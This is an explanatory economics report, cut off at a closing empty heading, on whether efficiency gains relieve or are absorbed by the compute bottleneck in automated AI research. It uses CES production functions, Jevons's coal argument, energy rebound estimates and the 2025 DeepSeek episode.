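# Compute-saving methods, the Jevons effect and the compute bottleneck in automated AI research

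## Why computing power may limit automated AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers, such as proposing changes to a model, writing the code to test them and interpreting the results. AI agents already do some of this work daily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays of effort for every workday by the company's research staff. A laboratory can add AI labor much faster than it can hire people. But research also needs chips to test ideas, and these take longer to obtain because they have to be manufactured and data centers have to be built to house and power them.

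The compute bottleneck is the limit that a shortage of chips may put on automated AI research ("compute" is the field's word for computing power). This limit is hard to reason about because laboratories keep finding methods that get the same result from less computation, which changes how much research a given number of chips can support. These savings might ease the bottleneck, or laboratories might use them up on larger and more numerous experiments, much as cheaper steam power once raised the demand for coal. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. How fast AI could improve once machines do most of the research depends in part on which of these happens.

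### What an experiment is

A modern AI model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are tuned on many examples during training. In a typical machine-learning experiment, researchers train a model with one change to the training setup, such as a different mix of data or a new rule for adjusting the parameters, and compare its test scores with those of a model without the change. Theory seldom predicts the result well enough for researchers to skip the run. They start with small models and repeat promising experiments on larger ones, because some changes help small models but not large ones, or the reverse.

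Large training experiments cost far more than small ones. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every word fragment in the training text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations to a cost by dividing them by the number a chip completes in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. With the type of chip they assume, running at 30% of its peak speed and renting for $2 an hour, a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion word fragments of text costs about $225 to train. A model with a hundred times the parameters and a hundred times the text costs ten thousand times as much, or about $2.2 million.

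### Where a laboratory's computation goes

Research compute is the computation a laboratory spends on experiments and development, including trial runs at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models that are never released. The final training run produces the version of a model that the laboratory releases. Inference is the computation used to run the finished model when customers query it.

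The final training run accounts for a small part of the cost of developing a model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of this paid for the final runs of released models. They estimate the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Shares of spending somewhat overstate how much arithmetic the experiments perform, because chips sit idle more often between failed jobs and debugging sessions than in a carefully planned final run. The OpenAI figures also come from investor documents that partly relied on projections.

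Serving customers cost OpenAI another $1.8 billion in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, used for its estimate. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and development and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By then its total stock of chips had grown more than fourfold in a year, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 processors. A laboratory short of chips for research could take them from serving customers or from final training runs, but OpenAI's final runs in 2024 used too little computing power to free up much.

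More efficient methods are a third source of computing power. Compute efficiency is how much model performance or research output one unit of computation yields. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve found algorithms that cut the training time of a large language model by 1%, so the laboratory can train the same model and use one in every hundred chip-hours for something else.

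### Why faster researchers do not mean equally fast research

Suppose a laboratory has a hundred researchers and enough chips for fifty sizeable experiments a week. If AI agents multiply its labor by ten, it will have ten times as many ideas and ten times as much code, but its chips will still run only fifty experiments a week. The agents can improve those experiments by weeding out bad proposals, catching bugs before a run starts and stopping hopeless runs early. At some point, though, every run will be about as informative as it can be, and more labor will add little. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes labor and compute as dependent on each other, because researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work and the chips have nothing worth running without researchers.

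How much labor a given speed-up requires depends on how much weight labor and compute each have. In the simplest model, research labor and experiment compute multiply each other and count equally, so with compute fixed, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Doubling the pace at which researchers find better methods then takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Tadepalli gives labor slightly more weight (labor to the power 0.55, compute to the power 0.45), so doubling the pace takes about three and a half times the labor. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress and thinks it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

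A shortage of good ideas, as well as of chips, can limit automated AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test in which AI agents were asked to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments. These early results, from October 2026, cover only one technique, but they suggest that the quality of the agents' ideas was still holding back full automation at that point. A shortage of computing power limits research most once AI agents can produce good enough ideas.

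### What AI researchers expected

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a human, which would multiply the company's labor by 900. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on separate chips. Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published the answers a year later in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025).

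Most of the five said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more labor would not bring an enormous speed-up. The five estimated that with 900 times the labor, overall AI progress would run at about 2 to 20 times its normal pace, which is a modest gain for that much labor even at the top of the range.

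The top of the range also comes from one researcher, who thought that 60 years of ordinary progress would fit into three. The most cautious of the five expected three years of progress to take two, a speed-up of only 1.5 times, and thirty years of progress to take ten. A third expected the first three years' worth of progress to arrive ten times as fast, but ten years' worth to still take three or four years. This pattern would make sense if abundant labor first made the improvements that need little computing power and then had to wait for chips, though the researcher attached "very wide bars" to the numbers.

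The five researchers disagreed most about how much more research a fixed amount of compute could support. One estimated that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up experimental work by 5%, while another estimated a tenfold speed-up. Doubters noted that some techniques may work only on larger models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant by rewarding answers that people prefer, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might well have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory that tested it only on small models could have discarded it. A more optimistic researcher thought efficiency could double in each of four areas: lower-precision arithmetic, architecture, the choice of data and the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters).

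Any number drawn from these interviews has weak support, because they covered only five people, whom the interviewers reached through their own professional networks. Forethought itself thinks these five mainly represent researchers who expect fast progress. They also answered well before AI agents did much of anyone's research. The interviews are better evidence of where insiders saw the constraint than of how severe it is.

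### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists have a standard way to write down how far one input can stand in for another, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this formula to AI research. Y is the pace at which AI software improves, K is research compute, and L is cognitive labor, human or artificial. All three are set to 1 at today's levels, so Y = 5 means five times the present pace. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor; Forethought uses 0.5. The outer exponent 1/ρ makes the pace double when both inputs double.

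The remaining parameter, ρ, determines how easily labor can replace compute. It is often easier to work with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use about σ times 10% more compute per worker. When σ is above 1 (ρ between 0 and 1), labor and compute are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for missing chips. When σ is below 1 (ρ negative), they are complements, and a shortage of either limits what the other can contribute. When σ = 1 (ρ = 0), the formula becomes the simple multiplication that Cotra uses, known as the Cobb-Douglas function.

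When ρ is negative, compute becomes a bottleneck as labor grows without limit. A huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so the labor term (1−α)L^ρ approaches zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ) × K, which equals 2^(−1/ρ) when α = 0.5 and K = 1. Adding AI researchers, or making them smarter or faster, cannot push the pace above this ceiling while compute stays fixed. The table gives the ceiling for four values of ρ, along with the pace at 10 and 900 times today's labor.

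| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labor | Pace with 900 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 30 | none |

The four rows are fairly close together at ten times the labor and differ widely only at much larger multiples, so an observer of the first stage of automation will have trouble telling which row applies. The interviewed researchers' estimates do not resolve this either. They range from 2 to 20 for 900 times the labor, which covers most of the fourth column, and the comparison is loose because compute kept growing in the researchers' scenario.

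The ceiling limits the speed of progress, and a steady 32 times today's pace would still be extraordinary. With a fixed stock of chips, however, the pace would probably start to fall, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and each further improvement takes more experiments.

The right value of ρ for AI research is uncertain. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. The −0.4 in the table corresponds to an estimate of σ = 0.7 for American manufacturing, which Epoch AI cited as a reason to expect that a burst of progress from software alone would soon stall. Forethought finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. Its best argument is that the economists' data come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automation could change it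 by factors of thousands. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model first, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. These are good reasons to doubt that the manufacturing estimate applies to AI research, but they don't establish a better one, and Forethought's range rests largely on its author's reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ directly for AI laboratories and got values above and below 1, depending on how they counted experiments.

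The ceiling is proportional to K, so doubling the number of chips would double it. The dispute is over whether using the same chips twice as efficiently would also double it. One answer, called relief, is that an efficiency gain lets a laboratory run more of the experiments that progress depends on with the same chips, which raises the ceiling. The other, called absorption, is that those experiments grow in size as the methods improve, so the same chips run no more of them than before and the ceiling does not change.

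## When a more efficient method makes a laboratory want more compute

Suppose a new method lets a laboratory run its usual experiments on half the chips. The laboratory might then want fewer chips, or it might want more because each added chip now supports twice as much research. Economists have studied this question for other resources since the 1860s, and their reasoning about coal and energy also gives the conditions under which a laboratory would want more chips.

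### Jevons's argument about coal

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that using fuel more economically usually raises consumption. Many people in Britain at the time feared that the country would run short of coal, and optimists replied that better engines and furnaces would make up for the shortage. Engines had plenty of room to improve, since a good steam engine got only about a sixth of the possible work out of its fuel. But Jevons thought it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate the economical use of fuel with lower consumption.

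Jevons reasoned that the coal an industry burns equals its number of factories times the average amount each one burns. If a better blast furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, iron making becomes more profitable and new capital enters the trade. The price of iron falls, customers buy more of it, and the additional furnaces eventually burn more coal than the improvement saved. Jevons conceded that this might not happen in every industry, but he expected total coal consumption to rise anyway because growth in one industry stimulates others that also burn coal.

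Jevons's most striking figures come from Scotland. After ironmakers there learned to blow heated air into their furnaces, coal use per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former level. Total coal consumption then grew tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. The figures do not show how much of this growth came from cheaper iron and how much would have happened with the old furnaces, because railways and machinery were raising the demand for iron in the same decades.

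The history of the steam engine suggests that an efficiency gain raises consumption most when many potential uses are slightly too expensive. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it was too costly to run, and Jevons remarked that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Over the following century engineers raised the work done per bushel of coal ten- to fifteenfold, and steam power spread from draining mines to running factories. Jevons expected further improvements to spread the use of steam plows and steamships, which were then close to profitable. Some research experiments are likewise too expensive to run, and they use no compute until a more efficient method makes them affordable.

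Jevons limited his claim to industry. Household fires burned about a third of Britain's coal, and he thought that coal saved there would mostly stay in the ground for later generations. A family that heats its rooms with less coal has no product to sell more cheaply to more customers.

Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) points out that Jevons's argument contains a mild claim and a strong one. The mild claim is that extra use will cancel part of a saving, so consumption falls by less than engineers expect. The strong claim is that extra use can exceed the saving, so consumption rises. Neither is really a paradox, because the argument doesn't contradict itself. The strong claim holds only if customers buy much more when the price falls, and the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) stresses that this isn't true of every good.

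### How to measure rebound

Economists call the cancelled part of a saving the rebound. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, gives the usual definition:

R = 1 − (actual saving ÷ potential saving)

The potential saving is what the more efficient method would save if people did as much work as before. If a laboratory uses 100 units of research compute and finds a way to do the same work with 80, the potential saving is 20. If its use falls to 90, the actual saving is 10 and the rebound, the share of the potential saving that is lost, is 50%. If its use stays at 100, the rebound is 100%. If its use rises to 110, the actual saving is minus 10 and the rebound is 150%. A rebound above 100% is the Jevons effect, which energy economists also call backfire.

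For small gains in efficiency, the rebound can be calculated more simply as one plus the percentage change in use for each 1% gain. If use does not change, the rebound is 100%, and if use falls by the full 1%, the rebound is zero.

Both versions compare actual use with what use would have been without the new method. This matters for AI because laboratories add chips every year for many reasons. A laboratory that finds a better method in January and owns more chips in December is not necessarily an example of the Jevons effect, because it might have bought those chips anyway.

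The size of the rebound also depends on whose behavior is counted. Direct rebound is the extra use of the service that has become cheaper, such as the additional miles people drive in a car that needs less fuel. Indirect rebound comes from related spending, as when a driver uses the money saved on gasoline to buy a flight. Economy-wide rebound adds the effects of changes in prices and growth. University of Sussex's *Why ‘rebound effects’ may cut energy savings in half* (2021) describes it as the net result of many such adjustments throughout a nation or the world. A laboratory's direct rebound consists of the additional experiments it runs because each one needs less computation. A rival that copies the method and buys chips to use it adds to the industry's rebound but not to the first laboratory's.

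### What economists have found about energy

Most estimates of energy rebound are below 100%. Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates*, combined 1,118 estimates for households from 43 studies and found an average rebound of about 41 to 52%. *The rebound effect in road transport*, which combines 1,120 estimates from 74 studies, reports a lower direct rebound for drivers, at 10 to 12% in the short run and 26 to 29% in the long run. Drivers with more efficient cars travel somewhat more but still burn less fuel overall.

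Estimates for whole economies tend to be higher. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings. Most of the 21 studies that simulate an entire economy put the rebound below 100%, but a few do not. One model of Scotland gives more than 130%, while a similar model of the United Kingdom gives about 30%. Brockway and colleagues explain most of the gap by Scotland's large electricity exports to England and Wales, which let its power producers sell much more when their costs fall. Jevons described something similar in the iron trade.

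At the high end, Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2021) estimate that 78 to 101% of the energy saving from efficiency improvements in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States had disappeared after two years. Lighting is another case of rebound near 100%. Stern cites work showing that people have spent a constant share of national income on light for three centuries, although lamps have become vastly more efficient. This implies a direct rebound of 100% if cheaper light came entirely from better lamps and demand for light grew in step with incomes. Stern's own survey finds no definitive figure for the rebound across the whole economy.

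An AI laboratory resembles a manufacturer more than a household, because it uses compute to produce something else. The evidence on manufacturers is especially thin. DESNZ's *Industrial Energy and Resource Efficiency Rebound Effects* (2026), a review for the British government's energy department, found only 17 suitable studies of industrial energy efficiency. Their estimates of rebound run from 18 to 134% in models that simulate all markets at once, from 1 to 25% in models built on economy-wide statistics, and from 20 to over 200% in direct statistical analyses, which typically use data on individual firms. Method explains more of this spread than industry does. The review also found limited evidence that rebound is higher in industries where energy makes up more of the cost.

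We can't assume from these figures that rebound is always above or always below 100%. Epoch AI contrasts water, where greater efficiency has often raised total use, with cars, where better fuel economy has mostly just cut costs. It concludes that an analogy with energy can't settle the question for AI, and that the answer depends on how readily buyers switch to AI when it gets cheaper. A laboratory that buys compute for research similarly chooses how much research to do and how much of it to do with chips rather than people.

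### A condition for research

Suppose a laboratory can hire researchers at a constant wage and rent chips at a constant price, and that it always picks the cheapest mix of the two. Whether an efficiency gain raises its demand for chips depends on three numbers:

- s is compute's share of the cost of research.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, as in the CES formula.
- η is the price elasticity of demand for research progress. If progress becomes 1% cheaper, the laboratory buys η% more of it.

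The condition below is this report's own application of textbook price theory to an AI laboratory, not a published finding. It assumes that doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress, and it holds exactly for small gains.

Effective compute is the number of chips multiplied by their efficiency. If efficiency rises by 1%, the price of a unit of effective compute falls by 1%, and the laboratory responds in two ways. It substitutes compute for labor, so the effective compute used per unit of progress rises by (1−s)·σ percent. And because a unit of progress now costs s percent less, the laboratory buys s·η percent more progress.

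Together these responses raise the demand for effective compute by s·η + (1−s)·σ percent. Each chip already supplies 1% more of it, so the demand for chips changes by that sum minus one. The sum is therefore the rebound, and the Jevons effect occurs when

s·η + (1−s)·σ > 1

The left side is a weighted average of η and σ, so it can exceed 1 only if at least one of them does. If labor and compute are complements (σ below 1), η must exceed 1, so the result depends on how strongly the laboratory expands its research when progress gets cheaper.

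A laboratory that spends $50 million on chips and $50 million on researchers has s = 0.5. If its research budget stays fixed at $100 million, then η = 1, because a 1% fall in the cost of progress lets it buy 1% more. With σ = 0.5, the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is below the threshold of 1. If efficiency rises by 10%, the laboratory cuts its spending on chips to about $48.8 million and moves the other $1.2 million to researchers, because labor has become the scarcer input. It then does more research than before with fewer chips.

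If the same laboratory expands its budget when research becomes a better investment, with η = 2, the sum is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. After the same 10% gain, total research spending rises to about $104.8 million, with $51.2 million going to chips and $53.7 million to researchers. Demand for chips rises by about 2.3%, even though σ has not changed. With these values of s and σ, the gain raises demand for chips only if η is above 1.5.

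When compute makes up nearly all of the cost, s approaches 1 and the condition becomes η > 1. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, derive a condition of this form for companies that build products on AI models. In their model, spending on AI rises after a price cut if demand grows by more than 1% for each 1% fall in price. This can happen because customers buy more of the finished product, or because developers switch to designs that use more computation per task, such as agents that reason for longer. A laboratory can similarly run more experiments or larger ones. However, their result concerns the sale of AI services, and they derive it from assumptions about developers' behavior instead of estimating it from data.

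Even if AI can always use more compute, a Jevons effect still depends on the elasticity. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand from models that reason at length has no natural saturation point as long as more compute yields better performance. Suppose, however, that every doubling of effective compute adds the same value and that compute is the only cost. More compute always helps, but the value of one additional chip depends only on the number of chips, not on how efficient they are. After an efficiency gain, the laboratory would therefore buy exactly as many chips as before, a rebound of 100%. It would buy more only if returns diminished more slowly than this.

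### Why busy chips prove little

Checking whether a laboratory uses more compute after its methods improve won't reveal a Jevons effect in the short run. New chips take time to arrive, and a laboratory with a backlog of experiments already uses every chip it has. If its methods become twice as efficient in March, it will still be using all its chips in April, just as it was in February.

By the definition above, unchanged use means a rebound of 100%, but here that figure doesn't show whether the laboratory wants more compute. A laboratory would use all its chips whether it had just satisfied its most urgent needs or just discovered a hundred worthwhile new experiments. In the second case, it would be willing to pay more for an additional chip.

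The marginal value of research compute is the extra progress a laboratory gets from one more unit of it. When this value rises, the laboratory has a reason to outbid others for chips, take them from other uses or order more. If it falls, the laboratory has a reason to spend its next dollar on something else, even if all its chips are in use.

### When a saving makes each chip more valuable

Labor also takes time to adjust, so the short-run question holds both the researchers and the chips fixed and changes only efficiency. Let A be compute efficiency, equal to 1 before the gain. The CES formula then becomes

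Y = [α(AK)^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

and the marginal value of compute is the derivative of Y with respect to K:

∂Y/∂K = α · A^ρ · K^(ρ−1) · Y^(1−ρ)

A 1% rise in A changes the factor A^ρ by ρ percent. It also raises Y by s percent, where s now means the elasticity of progress with respect to compute, or how many percent progress rises when compute rises by 1%. This changes the last factor by (1−ρ)·s percent. Adding the two and replacing ρ with 1 − 1/σ gives a total change of 1 − (1−s)/σ percent, which is positive when

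s + σ > 1

This inequality reflects two opposing effects. Each chip does more work, which makes it more valuable. But effective compute also becomes more plentiful relative to labor, so each unit of work adds less. The second effect is weak when labor can easily replace compute, or when labor is so abundant that research still depends mostly on compute.

The same inequality follows from a formula for energy use by the economist Harry Saunders, which Stern reports as R = σ/(1−s), where s is energy's share of cost. The formula applies when energy has a fixed price and the other inputs do not change. R exceeds 100% exactly when s + σ exceeds 1. The application to research compute and the numerical examples that follow are new. The examples assume that every unit of progress is worth the same amount, however much progress the laboratory makes.

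The table shows the result for α = 0.5, ρ = −1 (so σ = 0.5) and a stock of chips fixed at K = 1.

| Labor (L) | Efficiency (A) | Pace of progress (Y) | s + σ | Marginal value of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.78 |

With today's labor, the laboratory starts on the line and drops below it as soon as efficiency improves. Doubling efficiency speeds up research by a third but lowers the marginal value of compute from 0.50 to 0.44. The laboratory then has a little more effective compute than its researchers can use well, and it would gain more by spending its next dollar on hiring.

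With ten times the labor, the same doubling of efficiency raises the marginal value of compute from 1.65 to 2.78, because each chip tests twice as much and plenty of work remains for another chip. The pace of research rises by 83%. The marginal value would peak at 5 when efficiency reached ten times its starting level, and would fall back to 1.65 only at a hundred times that level.

The second case matters most for automated AI research. When labor is abundant and chips are scarce, an efficiency gain can speed up research considerably and still make each additional chip more valuable to the laboratory. A laboratory's rising demand for chips is therefore poor evidence that its savings have been wasted or used up by larger experiments. In the table, every saving goes into additional useful work, which is pure relief, and demand for chips still rises.

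This result is sensitive to the assumption that each further unit of progress is worth as much as the last. If it is worth less, part of the gain in marginal value disappears. With η as defined above, the condition for a rise becomes (1−s)/σ + s/η < 1. At the starting point with ten times the labor, η must be greater than about 1.1. A laboratory with a fixed research target and little use for progress beyond it would not meet this requirement. A laboratory competing for customers probably would, but η has not been measured directly.

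The inequality also explains why energy is a poor guide to research compute. Stern puts energy's share of costs in developed economies at 0.1 or less, so the Jevons effect would require a σ of about 0.9 or higher. In the research he cites, σ for energy is between 0.6 and 1, which mostly leaves the rebound below 100%. If compute has a weight of 0.45 in research, σ only has to exceed 0.55. A degree of substitutability that produces a moderate rebound in a typical factory could therefore produce a Jevons effect in an AI laboratory.

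### How many more chips a laboratory would buy

Over a longer period, the laboratory can respond to a higher marginal value of compute by buying more chips. A simple case uses the exponents from Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic, in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Here s = 0.45 and σ = 1, so s + σ = 1.45, well above the threshold. Suppose that labor stays fixed, chips are available at a constant price, and every unit of progress is worth the same.

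The marginal value of compute is then proportional to A^0.45 × K^(−0.55). The laboratory keeps buying chips until this value falls to their price. If efficiency doubles, the laboratory increases K by a factor of 2^(0.45/0.55), or about 1.76. With 76% more chips, each twice as productive, it can run about 3.5 times as many experiments of the old size. Progress is about 1.76 times as fast as before, compared with 1.37 times if the laboratory had bought no extra chips.

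Like the table, this calculation is a derivation, not a forecast. Assuming fixed labor lowers the estimated purchases, because a laboratory that could also hire at a constant wage would expand further. Assuming constant value per unit of progress raises them. With η = 2, doubling efficiency leads the laboratory to buy only 1.22 times as much compute and run 2.4 times as many experiments, and with η = 1 it buys no extra chips. The experiment count also assumes that experiments stay the same size.

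The assumption that chip prices stay constant may be the least realistic one when many laboratories improve their methods at once. If they all try to buy 76% more chips and manufacturers cannot supply them, the price rises. In the extreme case where no additional chips are for sale, the laboratory runs twice as many experiments as before on the chips it has, and would pay up to 37% more than before for another chip.

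## The 2025 dispute over DeepSeek and the demand for compute

In January 2025 investors and AI executives argued publicly about whether a large efficiency gain would lower or raise demand for chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released models that nearly matched the best American ones and reported training them with far less computing power. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, and the head of Microsoft responded to the panic by citing Jevons. Most of the argument concerned chips for serving customers and for final training runs, and it dealt with research experiments only indirectly.

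### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is V3 with further training to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 model did. Anyone could download both models. A week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded in Apple's store (Rogelberg, 2025, *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win for tech*).

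V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the computation, according to Epoch AI. Most of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into many small networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each word fragment. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each fragment, while Llama uses all 405 billion. Only the parameters in use add to the computation, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text, so this difference explains nearly all of the gap.

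A mixture-of-experts model wastes chips if most of the text goes to a few experts while the others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by penalizing uneven use during training, but the penalty also interferes with training the model to predict text. DeepSeek instead made overused experts less likely to be selected and underused ones more likely, and needed almost no penalty. It also had one shared expert process every fragment of text, so that the specialized experts did not all have to learn the same common patterns.

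DeepSeek also saved memory with multi-head latent attention, which compresses what the model stores about earlier text. This helps mainly when the model is answering users. DeepSeek did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, so each chip could do more operations per second.

DeepSeek's technical report for V3 put the cost of training at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final training run, including the last stage of tuning. DeepSeek stated that the figure leaves out earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the further training that produced R1. At the three developers that Denain and Wu studied, final runs accounted for about 10 to 23% of computing costs for research and development. If DeepSeek was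 similar, developing V3 cost roughly $25 million to $58 million in computation.

News reports often compared the $5.6 million with the roughly $100 million that OpenAI spent on training GPT-4. But GPT-4 finished training about two years earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $11 million two years later. V3 was also a better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek may have been ahead of the trend, but by much less than a factor of eighteen.

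### Why Nvidia's shares fell

On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares dropped 13% before the market opened and closed down about 17%. Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet fell 3 to 4% during the day. According to Digitopoly, investors sold because they feared that the data centers Microsoft, Google and others had built or planned were worth less than they had thought. They also feared that Nvidia and companies in its supply chain, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC, would sell less than analysts had forecast.

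Both fears rest on the fact that the number of chips the industry needs equals the amount of AI work people want done multiplied by the chips each piece of work takes. If every developer copied DeepSeek and chips per piece of work fell by 90%, the amount of work would have to grow tenfold to keep chip sales level. Investors who sold for this reason were betting on a rebound below 100%, which is what economists usually find for energy.

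The size of the fall in share prices doesn't show how much investors expected demand for compute to rebound, because other worries also affect prices. For example, cheap open models could reduce the profits of the American companies that buy Nvidia's chips, even if people used more AI.

### Nadella's and Amodei's replies

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded the same day on LinkedIn with "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that AI use would soar as the technology became more efficient and accessible. But he gave no reason to expect use to grow enough to outweigh the saving on each answer, which a Jevons effect requires.

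Digitopoly reads Nadella's post more modestly, as a warning against assuming that chip use would fall a lot. On this reading Nadella was right, since nobody in January 2025 could have known how large the rebound would be. He also had an interest in calming investors, because Microsoft had put tens of billions of dollars into AI data centers.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a different argument two days later in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), an essay in favor of restricting chip sales to China. He estimated that better methods cut the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold a year, and that V3 was therefore roughly what one should have expected by then. But he argued that laboratories put all of these savings into training smarter models, because such models are so valuable, and typically spend more on training than before, up to what they can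 afford.

A laboratory could put the whole gain from better methods into a smarter model, as Amodei says, and still buy no more chips than it would have bought anyway. The claim that spending also rises is stronger, and it holds only if the returns to compute diminish slowly enough. A laboratory that already spends everything it can raise also needs new money, which it may get if the smarter model impresses investors or customers. Amodei had seen such decisions firsthand, but he gave no measurements in his essay that would separate the effect of better methods from that of general enthusiasm for AI.

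### Barnett's case for rising spending

In an article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett also predicted that better algorithms would raise spending on compute. One reason he gave is what he calls the performance effect. Larger training runs produce better models in a fairly predictable way. If a new algorithm raises the performance that a laboratory can expect from its largest run, that run becomes a better investment, and an even larger one may become worth paying for.

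Some methods mainly help developers who are behind. Distillation, which trains a cheap model to imitate an expensive one, mostly lets them match what the leaders have already achieved. Barnett calls this the access effect. By contrast, he expected V3's new attention method, load balancing and shared experts to keep improving performance at larger scales than anyone had yet tried, which would encourage the leading laboratories to train on more compute than they had planned.

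The other route is the substitution effect, which works through customers. When AI services become cheaper and better, companies use them in place of other inputs, above all human labor. If AI replaces those inputs easily enough (an elasticity of substitution above 1), spending on AI grows as a share of the economy even though each task costs less. If AI mainly complements other inputs, that share shrinks.

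Barnett thought the energy analogy proved nothing about AI and looked at the history of computing instead. The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. The share declined after the dot-com crash, even though computation kept getting cheaper, and was about 0.6% when Barnett wrote. He suggested markets became saturated, much as a person who owns a smartphone gains little from a second one.

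This history concerns cheaper hardware, but it is also relevant to better algorithms, because both lower the cost of doing a given job. In both cases, a rebound above 100% would raise total spending. A falling share of GDP doesn't rule that out, since spending can grow more slowly than the economy. Barnett notes that the computing industry expanded modestly in absolute terms after 2000.

Barnett's more direct evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms rapidly improved. He takes this to contradict the idea that better algorithms reduce spending. But the evidence doesn't show what laboratories would have spent without the better algorithms. In the same years, chips improved, investors grew more confident and customers began paying for AI products, all of which may also have raised spending.

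His forecast therefore depends mostly on whether AI will take over human work. If AI stalled at the level of a chatbot everyone already has, he would expect further efficiency gains to reduce spending. If it could do most jobs, businesses could move money from wages to computing. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, a hundred times the share of computing hardware.

By late 2026 businesses still used AI mostly during working hours. Ara Kharazian is the lead economist at Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company that can see how its customers use tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies bill. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) found that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees still start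 and supervise most AI work. This is evidence against large numbers of agents working around the clock, but it is weaker evidence against AI replacing workers, because AI could replace many workers and still be used mostly during working hours.

### Economists who doubted the analogy

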